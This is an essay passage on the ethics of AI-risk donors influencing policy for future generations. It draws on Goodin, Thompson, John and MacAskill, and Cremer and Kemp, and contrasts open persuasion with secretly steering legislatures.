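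The theorists who did most to develop this line of thought concluded that the public should openly adopt new institutions. Step 5 goes much further, because it would also justify a donor buying influence that nobody agreed to give her.

### Can people who do not exist yet have a say?

The political theorist Robert Goodin is the best-known defender of giving a say to everyone a decision affects. In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, he noticed that nobody knows whom a decision will affect until the voters have made it, so the principle cannot be used to decide who should vote. His solution was to include everyone the decision might affect, which could be nearly everybody. He wrote in *Democratically Binding* (2011) that in an ideal world democracy would not limit who gets a vote, though it would still limit what people vote about.

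People who already have the vote rarely want to share it. Goodin notes in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that middle-class Britons lost much of their interest in reform after they gained the vote in 1832. Working people could still organise and demand the vote for themselves, but future people never can, which is the best reason to think they need someone to speak for them.

But the principle does not settle how much of a say future people should have. The philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill expect them to outnumber us by thousands or millions to one. Hardly anybody proposes counting each of them equally in today's decisions, which would leave everyone now alive with almost no say.

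It is also hard to say which future people a decision harms. *Representing Future Generations* (Thompson 2010) discusses the non-identity problem, which arises because large policies change who meets whom and therefore who is born. A wasteful energy policy may leave the people of 2150 with a worse climate, but those particular people would never have existed without it, so it has not made them worse off. Extinction is an even harder case for the view that people affected by a decision should have a say in it, because people who are never born can't be affected. One can still think extinction would be a terrible loss, but not because those people had a right to a say.

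### Reforms that a public can adopt openly

Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher at Harvard, calls democracy's bias towards the living "presentism". He traces it partly to human impatience and partly to the democratic idea that people are the best judges of laws that affect them. Politicians also hold office for a few years and want results before they leave. Governments favour older voters over children who cannot vote yet, because older voters are numerous.

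Thompson thinks presentism has a good side, because a democracy that attends to its actual citizens is less likely to sacrifice them for the distant goals of zealots and revolutionaries. That risk gives donors a reason to hesitate before going around living voters for the sake of unborn ones.

Thompson proposes appointing trustees, either a commission of experts or an assembly of ordinary citizens. They could make the government publish how its actions would likely affect future citizens' ability to govern themselves, and could temporarily halt a law that threatened this ability. They could not overrule the legislature, because a court would review each challenge. Thompson limits them to protecting the democratic process because we know too little about what else future people will want.

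A donor could reply that extinction would end self-government, so preventing it is part of the trustees' job. That seems right, but the argument would not support every AI rule a donor might favour. Some ways of preventing a catastrophe, such as mass surveillance, would themselves damage self-government.

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, John and MacAskill propose that governments create research institutes for long-term questions and publish "posterity impact statements" for bills with lasting effects. They also propose a permanent futures assembly of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens, paid about as much as legislators, to advise the government on behalf of future generations. More tentatively, they suggest an upper house for future generations that would have to approve every law. Its members' pensions would depend on how well their decisions had turned out decades later.

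John and MacAskill's proposals are awkward for some AI-risk donors. The two writers favour random selection partly because it almost eliminates the influence of campaign finance, but several donors who worry about AI spent heavily on the 2026 elections. The proposed upper house would also have only a veto equal to the lower house's, so even two committed longtermists do not give future people power in proportion to their number.

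A public that sets up a futures assembly has agreed to give future people extra influence, knows who exercises it, and can take it back. Israel had a commissioner for future generations from 2001 to 2006, and Hungary had one from 2008 to 2012. Because these offices were short-lived, John and MacAskill conclude that reformers should start with less powerful institutions. A donor who pays for a fellow in a legislator's office may have the same concern for the future, but the public hasn't agreed to give the donor extra influence.

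Someone has to campaign for a futures assembly before one exists, and campaigns cost money. Donors can ethically fund such a campaign if they do so openly, but they cannot claim the assembly's authority while the public is still deciding whether to create it.

### Do voters neglect the future or distrust politicians?

People may oppose a policy with distant benefits because they do not care about the future, or because they doubt the benefits will ever arrive. In *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, Jacobs and Matthews (2012) tried to find out which, using a 2008 US survey experiment. Participants read about a reform that would immediately raise taxes and trim Social Security benefits to prevent a funding crisis. Some were told the crisis was five years away, and others 40 years.

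Jacobs and Matthews (2013) reported in *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* that support for a reform was nearly 20% higher when the crisis was five years away than when it was further off. But the delay mattered only to people with little trust in government, and it mattered much less when participants read that the reform would be easy to carry out. The researchers found little evidence that people were simply impatient or expected to die before seeing the benefits.

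Jacobs and Matthews (2015), in *Why citizens don't like paying for public goods*, then tested whether different institutions could overcome this distrust.

| Change to the proposal | Effect on support |
|---|---|
| Local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers, instead of Congress, manage road repairs funded by a higher fuel tax | One-third higher |
| A dedicated trust fund holds the new taxes | Higher |
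| Unelected, nonpartisan officials make the budget decisions | Little change |

Research in Britain also suggests that voters care about people who will live after them. Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, asked 2,405 people to choose between pairs of imaginary policies that would save lives. Participants preferred quick results, and among those aged 55 and over, a policy was 32 percentage points less likely to be chosen if its benefits came in 100 years instead of 10. If participants cared only about themselves, one would expect support to drop sharply once the benefits came after their own expected deaths, but it did not. They also much preferred saving 100,000 lives in the distant future to saving 500 within their own lifetimes.

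These experiments do not prove that voters value the future as much as longtermists would like. The larger number in Barnfield's comparison is 200 times the smaller one, and respondents gave up nothing by choosing an imaginary policy. Distrust may not be the explanation everywhere. In Finland, people only slightly preferred faster results, and their trust in politicians made no difference to that preference.

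Politicians may also neglect the future even when voters care about it. Barnfield cites research finding that voters don't reward spending on natural disaster preparedness, so politicians spend too little and later disasters do more damage. The case that legislatures neglect the future is therefore stronger than the case that the public doesn't value it.

If voters mainly doubt that a long-term policy will work, a donor-funded advocate can show them how it would work and design it so that later politicians cannot easily divert the money. Passing the policy without voters' knowledge would give them a new reason for distrust. The weak result for unelected officials suggests that taking decisions away from politicians does little to reassure people.

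### Who appoints the proxy?

A donor who speaks for future people has appointed herself, and they can't dismiss her or tell her that she has misunderstood what they want. By contrast, when a court appoints a guardian for a small child who has inherited a house, it can dismiss her if she sells the house cheaply to a friend, and the child may be able to sue when he grows up.

Thompson admits that his trustees would have much the same problem, since future citizens can't hold anyone accountable before they exist, so he gives them a narrow job and no final say. John and MacAskill propose delayed pensions so that somebody will eventually judge the work. The AI-risk donors face neither check. Other people can criticise their priorities, but a donor who has misjudged what the future needs can keep funding the mistake until the money runs out.

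The policies themselves are easier to correct, provided they are debated openly before they pass. Suppose a donor-backed law makes AI developers keep their safety tests secret so that terrorists can't learn from them, and five years later the secrecy turns out to mostly hide careless testing. If the legislature debated the law in public, opponents will remember who promised what, and members can repeal it. If the donor got it passed as an unexplained clause in a long spending bill, people may take years to connect the law with the harm.

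Some longtermists would answer that extinction is the one mistake nobody can correct, so society should not wait until it knows more. This is a good reason to act before the evidence is complete, but it leaves open whose evidence society should act on.

### Two donors with opposite forecasts

Two hypothetical donors, Ruth and Omar, both expect a trillion people to live in the future if humanity survives. Ruth believes that delaying advanced AI by five years would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, which would save ten billion lives on average. Omar thinks advanced AI is our best protection against engineered plagues, so he believes the same delay would raise the chance of extinction by one percentage point, which would mean ten billion fewer lives on average.

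Polls show that most Americans oppose both a five-year delay and a ban on state AI laws. Ruth pays a well-connected lobbyist to slip the delay into a spending bill the night before the vote. Omar pays another to slip in the ban. Both say that ten billion future people matter more than 340 million Americans.

Anyone who excuses Ruth on these grounds must also excuse Omar. The outcome would then depend on which of them hired the better lobbyist, and future people would be no better represented than before. At least one of the forecasts is badly wrong, and because both donors avoided debate, nobody had a chance to find out which before the vote.

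Ruth may say that she has better evidence for her forecast. If so, she has a good argument to put to the legislature, but as Estlund's reply to rule by experts implies, being right would not entitle her to decide for everyone else. Both donors could reasonably accept a rule that lets each of them publish research and campaign openly, and lets neither hide a law from the people who have to obey it. The test applies even if one forecast is better than the other.

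People who care about the long-run future do disagree in this way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's papers in the early 2000s did much to found the study of existential risk. He defined existential risk to include extinction and a permanent failure to develop advanced technology. A short delay need not become permanent, but two people could accept his definition and still disagree about whether to slow AI down. Marc Andreessen, one of the main funders of Leading the Future, has also argued that slowing AI would cost lives.

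### Cremer and Kemp's case for democratising risk

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp turned this sort of disagreement into a criticism of the whole field. Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had received more than $14 million from Open Philanthropy, and Kemp was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Jaan Tallinn had co-founded. They were therefore criticising a field that AI-risk donors had helped to build.

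They argued that a small and similar group of people had chosen the field's definitions for everyone. They called its main outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and said it combined three beliefs:

- **Transhumanism:** it would be good for people to develop into something beyond present-day humans.
- **Total utilitarianism:** we should maximise the total amount of well-being, including by adding happy people.
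- **Strong longtermism:** the effects on the far future often matter most when we choose what to do.

Few people hold all three, but together they affect what counts as a disaster. Cremer and Kemp pointed out that under Bostrom's definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major new technology, just as it would if a nuclear war killed everyone. Most people would probably see a large difference between the two.

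Definitions like this also influence policy. Cremer and Kemp complained that Toby Ord ranked AI as the greatest existential risk of the century but recommended safety research instead of stopping or delaying AI. That complaint is now dated, since the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023 and Dario Amodei called for a joint slowdown in 2026. But the change of advice supports their more general point that everyone else has to live with the result, whether a few people favour speed or delay.

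They wanted the field to recruit people from more disciplines, countries and income groups, and to study the causes of extinction separately from the ethics of the far future. They also wanted citizens to deliberate about which risks to take, and they wanted democratic oversight of the field's proposals. They expected this to prevent the worst abuses, because voters would be unlikely to agree to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the chance of a vast future civilisation.

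The 2024 version of *Democratising Risk* added that the techno-utopian approach is aligned with the interests of elites who themselves contribute to existential risk.

### Replies to Cremer and Kemp

Some readers of Cremer and Kemp's drafts denied that a single approach dominated the field. Cremer and Kemp's evidence for this dominance included citation counts of 1,046 for two of Bostrom's papers and 24 for a paper that offered an alternative. Those figures show that Bostrom was influential, but people also cite work they disagree with.

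Their evidence about who holds these views is thinner. They cite a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men, but we can infer little from it about the people who were working on AI risk 14 years later. They also had no survey of how many people in the general public hold the whole combination of beliefs, and said only that it was "likely" rare.

The most serious weakness in Cremer and Kemp's argument is the claim that diverse groups make better decisions. They rely on a mathematical model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a varied group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best individuals. But everyone in that model pursues the same goal by different methods. The model may support hiring engineers and historians to estimate a risk together, but it cannot settle a dispute between people who want different futures, which is the dispute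 Cremer and Kemp care most about.

Their historical evidence is mixed too. They treat the United States' decision to give one person, the president, the power to launch nuclear weapons as a retreat from democracy driven by fear. But the country was still holding elections, and voters have never made their leaders reverse the decision, so democratic procedures did not provide much of a fail-safe there.

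Longtermists have also defended pluralism. Several, including MacAskill, have written about how to act when we are unsure which moral theory is right. Ord wants humanity to reach safety first and then hold a "Long Reflection", in which people would decide together what future they want. Cremer and Kemp answered that we can't tell what safety requires without first deciding which futures are worth protecting. They added that some methods for handling moral uncertainty still end up following total utilitarianism, because the number of possible future people outweighs every other consideration.

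The dispute also raised the question of whether people who depend on donors can criticise them. In the post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer wrote that she and her co-author had lost friends and mentors over the paper and had argued with colleagues about whether funders would turn against them. She said some senior scholars had tried to stop its publication because they feared losing money from Open Philanthropy and similar funders, though she did not know whether that fear was justified. *Doing EA Better*, an anonymous critique by members of the movement, later described the same worry.

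MacAskill responded publicly that he was sorry and would be excited to fund detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. This was generous, and it is better for donors to fund critics than to punish them. But a critic who has to apply to the donor for money still depends on the donor, and outsiders can't see which criticisms are never written.

### Defer, persuade or evade

Hardly anyone believes that advocates for the future should always defer to the majority, which, taken literally, would stop people from campaigning for any unpopular cause. Cremer and Kemp come fairly close, because they say that the choice of which risks to take must be democratic. But even they let experts with strong arguments reject the public's moral intuitions.

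A more common view is that advocates may try to persuade the public and its representatives but must never get a policy adopted by keeping people from learning enough to object. Thompson's trustees and John and MacAskill's reforms fit this view, and the donors' defenders appeal to it when they call the funding ordinary persuasion. It permits paying for research that most people dislike and backing a bill that polls badly. It is much harder to reconcile with asking recipients to keep a licensing proposal offline, or with passing $24.3 million from unnamed donors to super PACs.

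The remaining view is that going around the majority is acceptable when the stakes are extreme enough. Of the writers Cremer and Kemp discuss, Bostrom comes nearest to this view. In a 2019 paper, he argued that if some future invention would let almost anyone destroy civilisation, only worldwide surveillance and preventive policing might save us. In 2002, he wrote that a country might be justified in striking first to stop another from developing a technology that could cause extinction. But he published both arguments under his own name and was describing what governments might do, not arguing that private donors may secretly steer a legislature.

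Others have defended parts of the idea. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it could be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly, and Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek defended this view in 2010. The political theorist Ross Mittiga has argued that a climate emergency could make some authoritarian measures legitimate. Someone could combine these arguments to defend evasion by donors, but none of the writers discussed here has done so.

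A donor who believed in going around the majority would have good reason not to say so publicly, so donors' silence is weak evidence of what they think. Still, donors who act this way cannot point to a worked-out public defence.

### How much depends on future people at all?

Many policies against catastrophic risk make sense even if we count only the benefits to people alive today. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI has a 1% chance of killing all 340 million living Americans in the next 20 years. That is 3.4 million deaths on average. A law that reduced the risk by a tenth would save 340,000 lives. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, so the law would be worth $3.4 trillion.

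Advocates who accept figures like these can appeal to voters' concern for their own safety and their children's. Most of SB 1047's requirements could be defended this way, since its definition of critical harm covered attacks that would kill people alive today. Polls already show majorities in favour of stricter AI rules, so there may be no hostile majority to bypass.

The interests of present and future people conflict when a policy harms living people more than it benefits them by making them safer. A 30-year ban on advanced AI might deprive a 70-year-old woman of a cure for her cancer while only slightly reducing the risk of extinction. By Bostrom's arithmetic, which allows for up to 10^54 future lives, almost any reduction in that risk would justify almost any harm to her, but she could understand this argument and still vote against the ban.
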